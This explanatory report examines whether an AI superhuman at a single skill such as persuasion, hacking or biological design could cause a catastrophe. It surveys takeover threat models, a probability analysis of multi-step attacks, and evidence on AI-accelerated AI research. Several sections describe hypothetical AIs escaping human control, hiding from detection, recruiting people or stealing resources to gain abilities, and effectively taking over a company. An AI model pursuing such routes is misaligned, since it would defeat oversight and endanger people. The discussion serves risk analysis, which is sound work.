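# Whether One Superhuman AI Skill Would Be Enough for Catastrophe

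## The claim and the words it depends on

Most arguments that artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe assume an AI that surpasses humans at nearly everything. The single-skill claim holds that an AI far better than any human at one thing, such as persuasion, hacking or biological design, could cause a catastrophe even if it were ordinary at everything else. Critics reply that one skill would not be enough, because every route to catastrophe also requires other abilities, physical means and time.

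A much-quoted sentence by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, comes close to this claim without stating it. On 25 October 2023 he wrote on Twitter, "i expect ai to be capable of superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman ..." The University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces the post with its timestamp and a count of 3.7 million views.

Altman predicted an order of arrival, but he gave no dates and did not call the interval between the two events dangerous. He described the consequences only as "strange", and Lee (2023), in *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*, reported that he had not elaborated. Marginal Revolution's *AI Worship* (2023), a post on an economics blog, called the prediction "clearly true" and took the strange outcomes to be AI-driven religions, starting with apps that let people talk to Jesus or Ram and ending with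 AIs that out-argue the human clergy. Lee's interviewees disagreed about whether the word "superhuman" applied to anything at all. Phil Siegel, founder of the Center for Advanced Preparedness and Threat Response Simulation, thought some AI was already superhuman. Aiden Buzzetti, president of the Bull Moose Project, an advocacy group, expected no more than the equivalent of "a human who is rhetorically gifted". Whether Altman was right has to be settled by evidence, though The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sam Altman warned of AI's "superhuman persuasion" in 2023* (2025) already states confidently that he was.

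*From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses "AGI", artificial general intelligence, for a system at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, and "ASI", artificial superintelligence, for one that far exceeds that level across virtually all of them. Altman compared persuasion with being "superhuman at general intelligence", which describes ASI. His prediction would therefore hold even if superhuman persuasion arrived after AGI, in a system that could already do most of what people do. The single-skill claim depends on a system with more uneven abilities than that.

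### Older and newer versions

The idea that an AI could be dangerous without being superintelligent is older than Altman's post. In *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (2018), Kaj Sotala contrasted it with the standard argument of the time, which readers mostly knew from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. According to that argument, an AGI could become superintelligent, and superintelligence would enable it to take over the world. Sotala observed that superintelligence matters here only because it is assumed to include whatever abilities a takeover requires. An AI with those abilities "and only those" would deserve the same concern, even if it were otherwise "dumb". He called such abilities crucial capabilities and listed social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare, adding that there were no doubt others.

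Sotala thinks that how good an AI would have to be at any of these depends on the defences it meets. A level of skill in biological warfare that would be catastrophic in a poorly prepared world might be manageable in a well-prepared one. He also doesn't think the skill must be superhuman, since whoever controls a nuclear power's arsenal could start a world war with ordinary human intelligence. In the full chapter, published in Polish as Sotala (2024), *Rozłączne scenariusze katastrofalnego ryzyka SI*, he adds the example of the Soviet biological weapons programme, which could produce some 90 to 100 tonnes of modified smallpox virus a year. He thinks nothing of the kind has happened because of the values of the people in charge, not because they lacked brilliance. These examples fit the single-skill claim poorly, though, because the people in them could cause a catastrophe through their positions,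 arsenals and factories, while the claim is that skill would be enough.

Sotala also does not quite make the claim. He writes of capabilities in the plural, and his chapter is mostly about AI advanced enough to count as general, although he notes that crucial capabilities could appear at any stage between narrow systems and superintelligence. He grants that an attack might require further abilities, such as rebuilding the infrastructure it had destroyed.

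In *Persuasion Tools*, Kokotajlo (2020) came nearer to a claim about one skill. His subject is software that makes its users better at persuading people. He asks in the subtitle about "AI takeover without AGI or agency", but his forecast was much milder. He expected slow progress and improving defences, with some deterioration in society's collective ability to work out what is true, "but not a massive one".

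The boldest recent statement of the claim is Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous*. It argues that if AI progress stays as uneven as it has been, the first society-wide risks should come from systems "superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre everywhere else". Its examples are a malicious expert using a biological model to develop a novel bioweapon, damaging cyberattacks at scale, and non-experts getting help to build a dirty bomb. It concedes that some risks, including loss of control, do depend on AGI.

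That concession fits the examples, since in the weapons examples a person supplies the motive and at least some of the plan. Transformer mostly describes what people could do with an AI's skill, while Sotala described an AI that attacks on its own initiative. Evidence for one claim does not necessarily support the other. A study of uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with an AI's help than without it, is directly relevant to Transformer's claim but only loosely relevant to Sotala's.

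### What counts as a skill

A skill is competence at a kind of task, not the capacity to learn new tasks. Eric Drexler, in a report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, argued that standard definitions of superintelligence conflate competence with learning, although the two are separable in principle and in practice. The difference matters here because an AI that began with one skill but could learn any other in an afternoon would not remain a single-skill system for long.

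The three skills that dominate the debate are the ones Sotala named, in slightly different words:

- Persuasion is a candidate because people already control the armies, laboratories and power stations, so an AI that could move the right people would need no machinery of its own. Sotala points out that a single person might do, if that person were a head of state.
- Hacking is a candidate because hospitals, banks and power grids depend on computers that an attacker can reach from a distance.
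- Biological design is a candidate because a pathogen spreads by itself once someone has released it. The systems in question include biological design tools, AI models that learn from biological data and then propose or evaluate molecules, proteins or genomes.

Social manipulation also appears among the "superpowers" that Bostrom thought a power-seeking AI would want, according to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading guide to his book.

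Whether one skill would be enough depends heavily on how broadly a writer defines it. *AI takes over using persuasion and manipulation*, a takeover scenario on the website TakeOverBench, features an AI that combines communication and social engineering with long-horizon planning. If persuasion includes long-horizon planning, it includes a good deal of general ability, and the claim that persuasion is enough becomes easier to defend but less informative. Narrow persuasion is changing someone's stated view in a conversation, while broad persuasion is getting people to do what one wants, including by deception, by cultivating relationships and by building movements.

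### How good is superhuman?

Superhuman ability in a single domain already exists. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, both have it. *From AGI to ASI* uses them as examples of systems that are superhuman without being superintelligent. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) describes a scale by Morris and colleagues that grades a system by the share of people it outperforms. A "competent" system outperforms more than 50% of people, an "expert" one more than 90%, a "virtuoso" more than 99%, and a "superhuman" one everyone. AlphaGo is superhuman at Go but does not reach "competent" at anything else.

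Companies have used "superhuman" more loosely. For its *o1 system card* (2024), a safety document that accompanied the o1 model, OpenAI collected posts from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change their minds. It gathered persuasive human replies to those posts and had models write their own. Human evaluators graded the persuasiveness of each reply from 1 to 5, for 3,000 evaluations in all. A model's score is the probability that a randomly chosen reply it wrote received a higher grade than a randomly chosen human one. The models scored between roughly 80% and 90%. OpenAI reserved the phrase "clear superhuman performance" for scores above 95%.

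A model could pass that mark and still be less persuasive than every outstanding human persuader, because such people write few of the replies on a public forum. OpenAI separately judged that o1 did not outperform top human writers. The test also didn't require anyone to change their mind. The evaluators graded arguments addressed to somebody else, so the test fell short of measuring even narrow persuasion.

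For the single-skill claim, "superhuman" has to mean clearly better than the best humans at the task. The world already has gifted demagogues, elite hacking teams and first-rate virologists, and it has so far survived them. An AI that only matched them could still be dangerous, because it would be cheap to run and could run in many copies, but that danger would come from quantity rather than superhuman skill. Comparisons between the three skills are rough because researchers measure them in different units. Persuasion studies usually report percentage points, here meaning points on a 0 to 100 scale of agreement. Hacking evaluations often count the steps an AI completes in a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks. Much of the work on biology measures uplift, which is how much AI help improves people's performance.

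### Catastrophe, and two kinds of advantage

Sotala's chapter sets the threshold for a catastrophic risk at ten million deaths, together with serious damage to human well-being on a global scale. Ten million is about one in every eight hundred people now alive. Other definitions give no number. The Washington think tank CNAS (2024) defines a catastrophe as an event that demands the highest levels of state response and whose effects are at first unmanageable or mismanaged, with large losses of life or economic vitality. That definition would include a long collapse of the power grid that killed far fewer than ten million people. In this report, "catastrophe" without qualification means ten million deaths or more. A death toll is a cruder measure, but it gives the two sides something definite to disagree about.

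An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's control over its future. Bales (2025), following the philosopher Toby Ord, gives an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation and a permanent dystopian dictatorship as examples that fall short of extinction.

Sotala matched each level of harm with the kind of power an AI would need to cause it. Bostrom had defined a decisive strategic advantage as a level of technology and other assets "sufficient to enable [an AI] to achieve complete world domination". Sotala thought this too demanding as a test of danger, because an AI might cause a catastrophe without dominating the world, for example by launching an attack that wiped out most of humanity and destroyed the AI as well. He therefore introduced the major strategic advantage, which is enough "to pose a catastrophic risk to human society" but need not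 bring lasting control. Someone can consistently believe that one superhuman skill could give an AI a major strategic advantage but never a decisive one.

### Broad agency

The single-skill claim is about AI without broad agency, which is the ability to make and carry out long plans across many domains, guided by an accurate picture of the world and of one's own place in it. Carlsmith (2021) gives the most careful account of the components of agency in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He worries about systems with three properties.

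*Advanced capability* means outperforming the best humans at some set of tasks that confer significant power in today's world. His examples include scientific research, political and military strategy, hacking and persuasion.

*Agentic planning* means using a model of the world to make and execute plans in pursuit of objectives. AlphaGo does this, but a language model that writes an excellent business plan on request is planning agentically only if it produces the plan to advance an objective of its own.

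A system has *strategic awareness* if the world model behind its plans covers power over people and the real environment. Such a system could work out, about as well as a human can, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop humans from switching it off. AlphaGo lacks strategic awareness because it models only the game of Go.

One superhuman skill, if it is the right one, could satisfy the first condition. The two sides disagree about how much harm is possible without the other two. Carlsmith insists on them because, he argues, an AI that does not seek power can do harm only with the power it already has, and will not fight to keep that power when people intervene. He compares such an AI to a nuclear meltdown, which is terrible but does not try to avoid being cleaned up. He finds it much harder to see why humans would fail to contain such a problem before it reached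 an existential scale. His argument does not rule out a catastrophe that kills ten million people. In a footnote, he also concedes that pathogens and computer viruses are a closer analogy than fallout because they replicate, although they too lack the relevant intelligence.

It is uncertain whether the skills will arrive without agency. Carlsmith lists translating languages, classifying proteins and predicting human responses as tasks that seem to need neither planning nor strategic awareness, at least at 2021 levels of performance, and he allows that the same may be true of most powerful skills. But planning is useful, and he thinks it may also emerge as a by-product of training a system on difficult tasks.

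Altman has since described a danger that involves no intent. In *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (Conversations with Tyler, 2025), an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, he said that people who think about AI safety mostly worry about bad actors who misuse AI or about a misaligned AI that takes over on purpose. He found a third possibility scarier, in which models "accidentally take over the world". In this scenario, the whole world talks to one model, which keeps learning from those conversations and subtly convinces everyone of something without aiming to. Cowen replied that, as a professor, he finds people pretty hard to persuade, and Altman said he hoped Cowen was right.

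## What it means for one skill to be enough

In Altman's story of an accidental takeover, the model has no plan and does not need one, because the whole world has already chosen to talk to it. It is unclear whether that makes persuasion enough. One could say that the model's persuasiveness caused the outcome, or that it was one cause and the billions of willing users were another. Much of the debate has the same ambiguity, since "one skill would be enough" can mean at least three things:

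- *The solo reading:* the AI causes the catastrophe by itself, with that skill and no other unusual ability.
- *The assisted reading:* the AI has the skill, and people or institutions supply whatever else the catastrophe requires, such as a motive, a plan, money or a laboratory.
- *The bootstrapping reading:* the AI uses the skill to acquire the rest, for instance by talking people into working for it.

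A writer can be right about one of these readings and wrong about another. Someone might object that an AI that only designs pathogens cannot rent a laboratory or release anything. That is a good objection to the solo reading, but it does not answer Transformer's argument, in which a malicious expert does both. Conversely, proving that a well-funded group could kill millions with such a design does not prove that the AI is dangerous when nobody wants to use it that way.

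Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, makes a similar distinction by sorting risks according to whether humans, AIs or both cause them. Chin classifies the risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as caused by humans. The model's capability is only a hazard, meaning a potential source of harm, and the harm follows if a malicious person uses it.

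### Testing the solo and assisted readings

Stockfish, a free chess program, plays far better than any human, but it is harmless on both the solo and assisted readings. It can only output chess moves, so it can't cause a catastrophe by itself, and chess skill wouldn't help a terrorist group kill anyone. The skill has to confer power, which is why Carlsmith limits his first condition to skills that do.

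Making money confers power, so a share-trading AI is a harder case. Readers of *Superintelligence 8* argued about one in the comments. One of them imagined a financial AI that could only place buy and sell orders, and thought it could still have catastrophic effects if it gained a very large share of the world's assets. Another replied that the world would close the stock markets for good before it let a single actor become so dominant. The reply seems right about an AI acting alone, which would probably not foresee the closure if it modelled only prices. But a third reader worried about the power that trillions in profits would give the AI's owners. This is the assisted reading, and closing the markets is a weaker answer to it because the owners could foresee the closure and move their money first.

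Stuxnet, the malicious program that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, is a real example of destructive software with no agency of its own. Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, reconstructed the attack from the code and from intelligence about the plant. The program spread through ordinary computers, then manipulated the industrial controllers to put physical stress on the centrifuges, whose fast-spinning rotors are fragile. Skill with code would not have been enough to design this, because the attack depended on details of the plant. Iran's centrifuges broke so often that the plant had a special system of valves for isolating the broken ones and venting excess gas pressure. The more complex of Stuxnet's two attack routines took over the controllers that operated those valves to raise the pressure.

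Once inside a controller, Stuxnet's code took over immediately, but people had chosen the target, studied the plant and written the plan into the program. Stuxnet is therefore weak evidence for the solo reading. It fits the assisted reading better, although the harm was far smaller than ten million deaths. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010), a preliminary assessment, reported that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010 and suggested that Stuxnet could have been the reason. Langner cautions that the trouble at Natanz might have had a completely different cause.

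Experts disagree about how much of the human contribution to Stuxnet was essential. Lindsay (2013) concluded in *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* that the complexity of turning code into a weapon makes attack harder, and defence more feasible, than people generally appreciate. Langner thinks that later attackers will not need the resources of a state, because Stuxnet outlines a general method that "can be taught in school and can ultimately be implemented in algorithms". If he is right, an AI could take over much of the engineering, including the work specific to the plant, but someone would still have to choose the target and want to destroy it.

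Sotala's example of an official with authority over a nuclear arsenal fits the assisted reading, since the state supplies everything except the order. But it mainly shows that the reading is too easy to satisfy. If institutions can supply everything else, any contribution is "enough", even a signature. The assisted reading is only worth arguing about if it also requires that the same people, with the same resources, would probably have failed without the AI. The official's case does not meet that condition, because nobody needs an AI to give the order.

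People may also supply the rest of what a catastrophe requires without meaning any harm. Sotala lists reasons an AI's creators might release it or put it in charge of a company, including competitive pressure, confidence in its safety and desperation. He also describes an AI that officially only advises a corporation but in practice runs it, because its advice has never been wrong and nobody wants to risk their job by going against it. In that scenario the AI gains control because of its ability, though business strategy is not a narrow skill.

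### The planning zombie

One argument for the assisted reading adapts Bostrom's thought experiment about a paperclip maximiser. In the original, an AI that wants to make as many paperclips as possible works out that it should convert all available matter, people included, into paperclips. The adapted version replaces this AI with a "planning zombie", which is extremely good at optimising but has no robust strategic planning or awareness of its situation. (The name alludes to the philosopher David Chalmers's zombies, imaginary beings that function as we do but experience nothing.)

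A human makes up for what the zombie lacks by writing the step-by-step plans, guiding it whenever it needs strategic judgement, shielding it from detection and deploying it more widely to gain more power. Everyone else ends up permanently disempowered, which is an existential catastrophe even though the AI never had broad agency. According to this argument, if powerful skills arrive before agency, such a catastrophe could come well before the one Carlsmith worries about.

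An obvious objection is that the agency has only moved from the AI to the person. Together they have advanced capability, planning and strategic awareness, so the pair meets all of Carlsmith's conditions and the story confirms his view. The reply is that it matters where the agency is. Law enforcement, access controls and international agreements can help prevent misuse, whereas preventing an AI from developing dangerous agency is an unsolved technical problem. A person who directs an AI also has to communicate with it and move resources, which other people may notice. One person can direct only so many systems, a limit that doesn't apply to autonomous AIs.

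This reply reasonably defends the assisted reading, under which somebody still has to do the planning, but it doesn't support the solo reading. Two of its points also make a human-directed catastrophe look less likely, because a plot is easier to stop if other people can notice it and it depends on one person's attention.

Another weakness of the argument is that it repeatedly relies on more than one skill. Its main illustration is an intelligence agency whose AI excels at three: cyber operations, social manipulation and strategic analysis. The last is close to the planning that a zombie is supposed to lack. The argument also appeals to AI's unprecedented breadth to explain why AI would be worse than earlier dual-use technologies. A broad range of superhuman skills might well be dangerous in human hands, but the single-skill claim requires the danger to come from one of them.

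### The hidden bundle

Superhuman persuasion or hacking may include long-range planning, an accurate model of other people, and the persistence to pursue a project for months. If so, an AI with one such skill would have much of what makes up broad agency, and it could not be ordinary at everything else.

How serious this objection is depends partly on how strong a skill must be to count as superhuman. According to *Superintelligence 8*, Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. An AI that could out-hack everyone on Earth while they were trying to stop it would presumably have to anticipate what they would do. The guide also reports his view that strength in a few narrow areas could be enough to take over much of the accessible universe. But he was describing an actor that has no opponents and is already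 patient and alert to existential risks, which assumes much of the planning ability it would need.

One way to test the objection is to ask what would be left of each skill without planning, persistence and modelling of people.

There is some experimental evidence on persuasion. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) studied whether persuaders plan around what other people know and want in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*. OpenAI's o3 model and ordinary online participants each tried to talk a target into choosing one of three policy proposals. The persuader knew everything about the proposals, while the target knew only part. Telling the target the right two facts would win it over, but telling it everything would push it towards another proposal. In the harder version of the game, the persuader also had to find out what the target knew and valued.

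When the targets were bots that responded only to relevant facts, o3 won 6% of the harder games and the human persuaders won 29%. When the researchers told the persuaders what the bot knew and valued, o3 won 65% and the humans won 22%. It seems o3 could use a description of someone's mind but was bad at obtaining one. When the researchers replaced the bots with people who played the same role, o3 won 51% of the harder games and the human persuaders won 34%, but with fewer than 50 games on each side, the difference was not statistically significant. o3 asked these people almost nothing and mostly gave them a lot of information.

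So persuasion without much planning around the target's mind can be about as good as an ordinary person's, well short of superhuman. These human targets were also fairly easy to persuade. By the values the researchers had given them, they almost never chose worse than the bot would have with the same information, and sometimes the persuader's proposal was better for both sides. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether an AI could talk someone into a disastrous act without understanding that person.

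Some models can plan around what others believe, at least in simple settings. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on goals such as making a character believe something false about where an object was. The models could only move objects and send characters in and out of rooms, so they had to control what each character saw. OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of the tasks and was the only model to outperform the human participants, though its performance varied more than theirs across settings.

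This was easier in one respect than the game Moore and colleagues used, because the characters were passive and the model could infer their beliefs from what it had let them see. But GPT-5 is a general-purpose model that nobody trained solely to plant beliefs. If models learn to plan around what others think and want as they become more capable in general, developers are less likely to end up with a superhuman persuader that is bad at planning.

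With the same things removed, hacking consists of finding flaws in software and writing code that exploits them. That skill is still valuable, and dangerous at scale, but it doesn't include deceiving employees, moving through a network unnoticed for weeks, or learning how the equipment controlled by the computers works, as Stuxnet's designers had to do.

Biological design is the best example of a single skill, because a tool that proposes protein sequences involves little planning and no knowledge of people. The tool's output is only a design, so someone still has to interpret it, obtain materials, deal with failed experiments and release the result.

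A defender of the single-skill claim could reply that one skill may include some planning. A chess engine looks many moves ahead but cannot plan anything outside chess, and a hacking AI might similarly plan only attacks. This is plausible for hacking but less so for persuasion, because persuaders have to deal with whatever their targets care about, which could be almost anything.

### Why perfecting one step has a limited effect

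Even a perfect skill does limited good, or harm, if the other steps remain difficult. Suppose that a catastrophe requires n independent steps, which succeed with probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ. The chance that a single attempt succeeds is

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If an AI makes the first step certain, p₁ becomes 1 and the chance of success rises from P to p₂ × … × pₙ, which equals P/p₁. Since real skills are imperfect, 1/p₁ is an upper limit on how much the AI can multiply the chance. An AI that helps with a step people already manage half the time can at most double the chance of success, while one that makes the least likely step certain could raise it much more.

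If an attempt requires five steps that each succeed with probability 0.1, to use invented numbers, its chance of success is 0.00001, or one in 100,000. Perfecting one step raises this to 0.0001, or one in 10,000. Many attempts can still make the overall chance of success high, because the chance of at least one success in N independent attempts is 1 − (1 − P)ᴺ, where P is the chance that a single attempt succeeds.

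| Number of attempts | All five steps at 0.1 | One step perfected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 10% | 63% |
| 100,000 | 63% | over 99.99% |

Repeated attempts strengthen the single-skill claim because one success is enough, however many attempts fail first. AI might also increase the number of attempts, since software is easy to copy. If it perfected one step and raised the number of attempts from 1,000 to 10,000, the chance of at least one success would rise from 1% to 63%.

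Ten thousand serious attempts at a catastrophe is a lot to assume, though. Sotala describes one way AIs themselves might make many attempts despite poor odds. In his scenario, many developers build AIs of modest ability, and these AIs turn on humanity early because each expects its chances to get even worse once a more capable rival appears.

The formula also explains why a skill that is useless on the solo reading can be enough on the assisted one. If nobody supplies a laboratory, the probability of the laboratory step is close to zero, so the product is too, however good the design is. If a competent group has everything except the design, the other probabilities are close to 1, and a superhuman designer could raise the product from negligible to large.

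Real steps are seldom independent. In general, perfecting a step multiplies the overall chance of success by 1/q, where q is the probability that someone who succeeds at all the other steps would have managed this one anyway. When the steps are independent, q equals p₁.

Competent groups tend to be good at many things, which makes q larger and the AI's contribution smaller. In the extreme case, one group in ten can manage all five steps and the rest can manage none. A group chosen at random still has a 0.1 chance of managing any given step, but its chance of managing all five is also 0.1, instead of the 0.00001 it would be if the steps were independent. Perfecting one step adds nothing, because the capable groups did not need the help and the others still fail at the remaining four steps.

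The correlation can also go the other way. The people willing and able to do everything else may be especially unlikely to have the missing skill. If only one in a hundred of them would have managed that step, perfecting it multiplies the danger by 100. Much of the worry about giving expert help to malicious non-experts depends on something like this being true.

Correlation between attempts usually weakens the claim. If the average chance of success per attempt stays at one in 10,000, but there is an even chance that some defence stops every attempt, the chance of at least one success in 10,000 attempts falls from 63% to about 43%. If the same obstacle almost always defeats everyone, 10,000 attempts are little more likely to produce a success than one. A failed attack may also lead governments to improve their defences, though attackers can learn from it too.

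The limit of 1/p₁ applies only if the skill helps with just one step. Persuasion might help with recruiting, raising money and getting past a guard. Perfecting two of the five steps in the example would multiply the chance by 100 instead of ten. The hidden bundle matters here too, because a broader skill is likely to improve more steps.

There may also be more than one route to catastrophe. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a short reference entry, distinguishes models in which several conditions must all hold from models in which any one of them is enough. Carlsmith's model requires all six of its conditions to hold, while in the AI safety researcher Nate Soares's model, any one of several conditions could cause a catastrophe. Sotala also prefers to think in terms of "A or B or C". Extra routes raise the total risk much as extra attempts do. But each route can be a chain of steps,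 and a single skill helps an AI only on the routes that use it.

Multiplying probabilities works worst for what Chin calls non-linear pathways, in which feedback loops can turn a minor disruption into a collapse. Chin's example is a highly optimised global supply chain. An attacker who set off such a collapse would not have to succeed at each later stage, because the system would spread the damage. Chin classes biological weapons as a linear risk, which is reasonable for the steps up to release, but a contagious pathogen can then spread without further help from the attacker.

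## Whether one skill can be used to gain the others

On the bootstrapping reading, an AI with one superhuman skill uses it to get whatever else a catastrophe requires. Much of the discussion of this idea goes back to chapter 6 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which lists six "cognitive superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8* summarises what each would be for:

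| Superpower | Use to an AI seeking control |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Making itself more intelligent |
| Strategizing | Achieving distant goals and overcoming opposition |
| Social manipulation | Escaping human control, winning support, steering what people do |
| Hacking | Stealing hardware, money and infrastructure, and escaping human control |
| Technology research | Creating military force, surveillance or space transport |
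| Economic productivity | Earning money to spend on the takeover |

Bostrom did not think an AI would need all six superpowers at the start. He expected AIs to differ widely in their skills and thought some narrow skills could be used to gain others. For example, an AI that was good at AI research might build its own social skills. In his takeover scenario, researchers make a "seed AI" that gradually comes to do most of the work of improving itself. During the intelligence explosion that follows, it may develop whichever superpowers it still lacks, and then it plans the takeover.

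In 2014 a reading group on the forum LessWrong extended the argument to the other superpowers. One participant agreed that intelligence amplification seemed the most important, but thought an AI could gain it in several ways. An AI with superhuman social manipulation could get human AI researchers to help. An AI only as persuasive as an ordinary person could probably do the same with a lot of money, which it could get through hacking or commerce. An AI that excelled at technology research could also make money if it had some basic ability to navigate the economy. Another participant imagined the share-trading AI setting off an intelligence explosion by hiring labour instead of doing the research itself.

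### The exchange, premise by premise

The extended argument has three premises:

1. The skill yields a resource, such as money, followers or stolen computers.
2. The resource buys the abilities the AI lacks.
3. Nobody stops the exchange before it is complete.

Some skills clearly yield resources. Persuaders recruit people and raise funds, and hackers steal. Biological design is less suited to this, because a protein sequence earns nothing until someone makes and sells a product. The money then goes to the company, and resources help the AI only if it controls them.

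It is less clear what the resource can buy. An AI with money can hire competent hackers, lobbyists and virologists, but it can't hire superhuman ones, because no such people exist. Competent people may be enough if only one step of the AI's plan requires superhuman skill, but someone has to manage them. A participant in the reading group pointed out that an AI might earn billions of dollars by trading, but that to get much further it would have to buy companies and run them.

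To buy a superhuman ability, an AI would have to pay for AI research, which takes computing power as well as researchers. Tadepalli (2026) notes in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that researchers who lack computing power can't find out which of their ideas work. An AI that talked fifty researchers into joining it would therefore still have to find them computers, and it would be competing with companies that have plenty of researchers and computers. The AI would also need time. One participant in the reading group observed that books don't contain the most sensitive technical and military knowledge, and that people would share it only as they came to trust the AI. By then a rival project might have overtaken it.

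Large payments, recruitment drives and data centres are also hard to hide, so people would have chances to intervene. A superhuman persuader might persuade them not to, but a superhuman trader has no special ability to do so. Interference is much less likely if the people involved want the AI to gain the other skills.

The chances of satisfying each premise multiply, like the chances of completing each step of an attack. If the three premises were independent and an AI had an even chance of satisfying each, it would gain the other skills one time in eight, and it would then still have to carry out the catastrophe.

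### Who decides what to acquire

The main objection to the argument is that an AI needs strategic ability to use one skill to gain the others. An AI that starts with persuasion has to recognise that it lacks, say, technical ability, work out that AI researchers could supply it, decide whom to approach, and do all this before anyone objects. The chess engine Stockfish could not use even a million devoted followers to gain other skills, because it cannot plan outside chess.

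The order in which an AI learns skills also matters. One member of the reading group argued that a self-improving AI should at first learn only what it needs to improve itself, since redesigning its own architecture might erase everything else it had learned. But an AI that could reason this way would already have much of the broad agency that is supposed to be unnecessary under the single-skill claim.

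Planning ability might not be enough either. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, a 2018 essay, argues that Bostrom uses "intelligence" in three senses: the ability to do most of the cognitive tasks humans can do, a single measurable quantity, and skill at prediction and planning. An AI that is intelligent in the first sense would have the superpowers, but only because it already exceeds humans at nearly everything. According to the essay, an AI that is merely good at prediction and planning is highly unlikely to gain them all, since scientific research and social manipulation require much more than that. A commenter replied that a few underlying features might account for nearly all human reasoning ability, in which case an AI could improve many skills by improving those few. Neither the essay nor the commenter had much evidence for how separate an AI's abilities would be.

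The participant who had proposed the exchanges gave the best reply to the objection about strategy, which was that he or she thought "basic-human-level strategy" would be enough for all of them. This is plausible. People of ordinary judgement start companies, hire specialists and launder stolen money, and an ordinary plan might achieve a great deal if one part of it worked superhumanly well. The participant was also unsure what superhuman strategy would look like, apart from superhuman skill in more specific domains.

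Broad agency does not have to be superhuman. An AI has it if it can plan as well as an ordinary person across many domains and for months at a time. The bootstrapping argument therefore shows at most that an AI with one superhuman skill and human-level agency could be dangerous. This still matters because such an AI might arrive before superintelligence. But the argument does not show that a tool without agency could acquire the other skills by itself.

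People could also do the planning for the AI. In one field they already do, and they pay for the computers as well.

### AI research

AI research is the strongest candidate for a skill that can be used to gain others, because it directly improves what AIs can do. The AI doesn't need to earn money and find someone to sell it the skills it lacks. AI companies also want AIs to gain new skills this way, so the AI doesn't have to deceive anyone.

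The best evidence on how well this works comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, published the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

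The public estimate is based on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though it thought other factors had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025.

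Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the pace of the researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out roughly how much more. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Capabilities depend on both training compute and the efficiency of algorithms, so if only the algorithms are improving faster than before, they have to improve at perhaps two to three times the old rate. Finding better algorithms in turn takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally,

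rate of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

Making progress two to three times as fast with the same experiment compute requires four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this to about ten, because faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Anthropic's staff informally reported a gain of about 12 times from using internal models. Cotra doubts that hiring any number of people could have sped up the company's research this much. If so, an AI that can do the research is worth far more than one that can only pay or persuade researchers to do it.

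How much of the acceleration comes from AI is disputed. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers have become faster has a strong incentive to buy them more compute for experiments. He uses a model in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Doubling progress then takes about 3.5 times as much labour if compute stays fixed, but only twice as much if compute also doubles. Allowing for such growth in compute, Tadepalli attributes less than 50% of the acceleration to AI.

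Commenting on METR's findings in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers a different explanation. OpenAI's rate of progress on the ordinary Epoch index roughly doubled in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models. AI agents were then too weak to have done much of the research. Anthropic's progress sped up similarly in late 2025, and it may have been getting the same benefit from the same training method a year later.

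METR's view that AI now accounts for most of the acceleration rests largely on evidence that outsiders can't see. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and Cotra says the redactions include the reasons for attributing the current pace to AI. METR also found no bottleneck that would obviously prevent further acceleration, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, regrets that the analysis of bottlenecks is redacted too. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AIs improve AIs.) The public numbers are less decisive. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. AI is probably speeding up Anthropic's research substantially, but the 80% figure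 is a guess, based partly on evidence that the people who made it couldn't publish.

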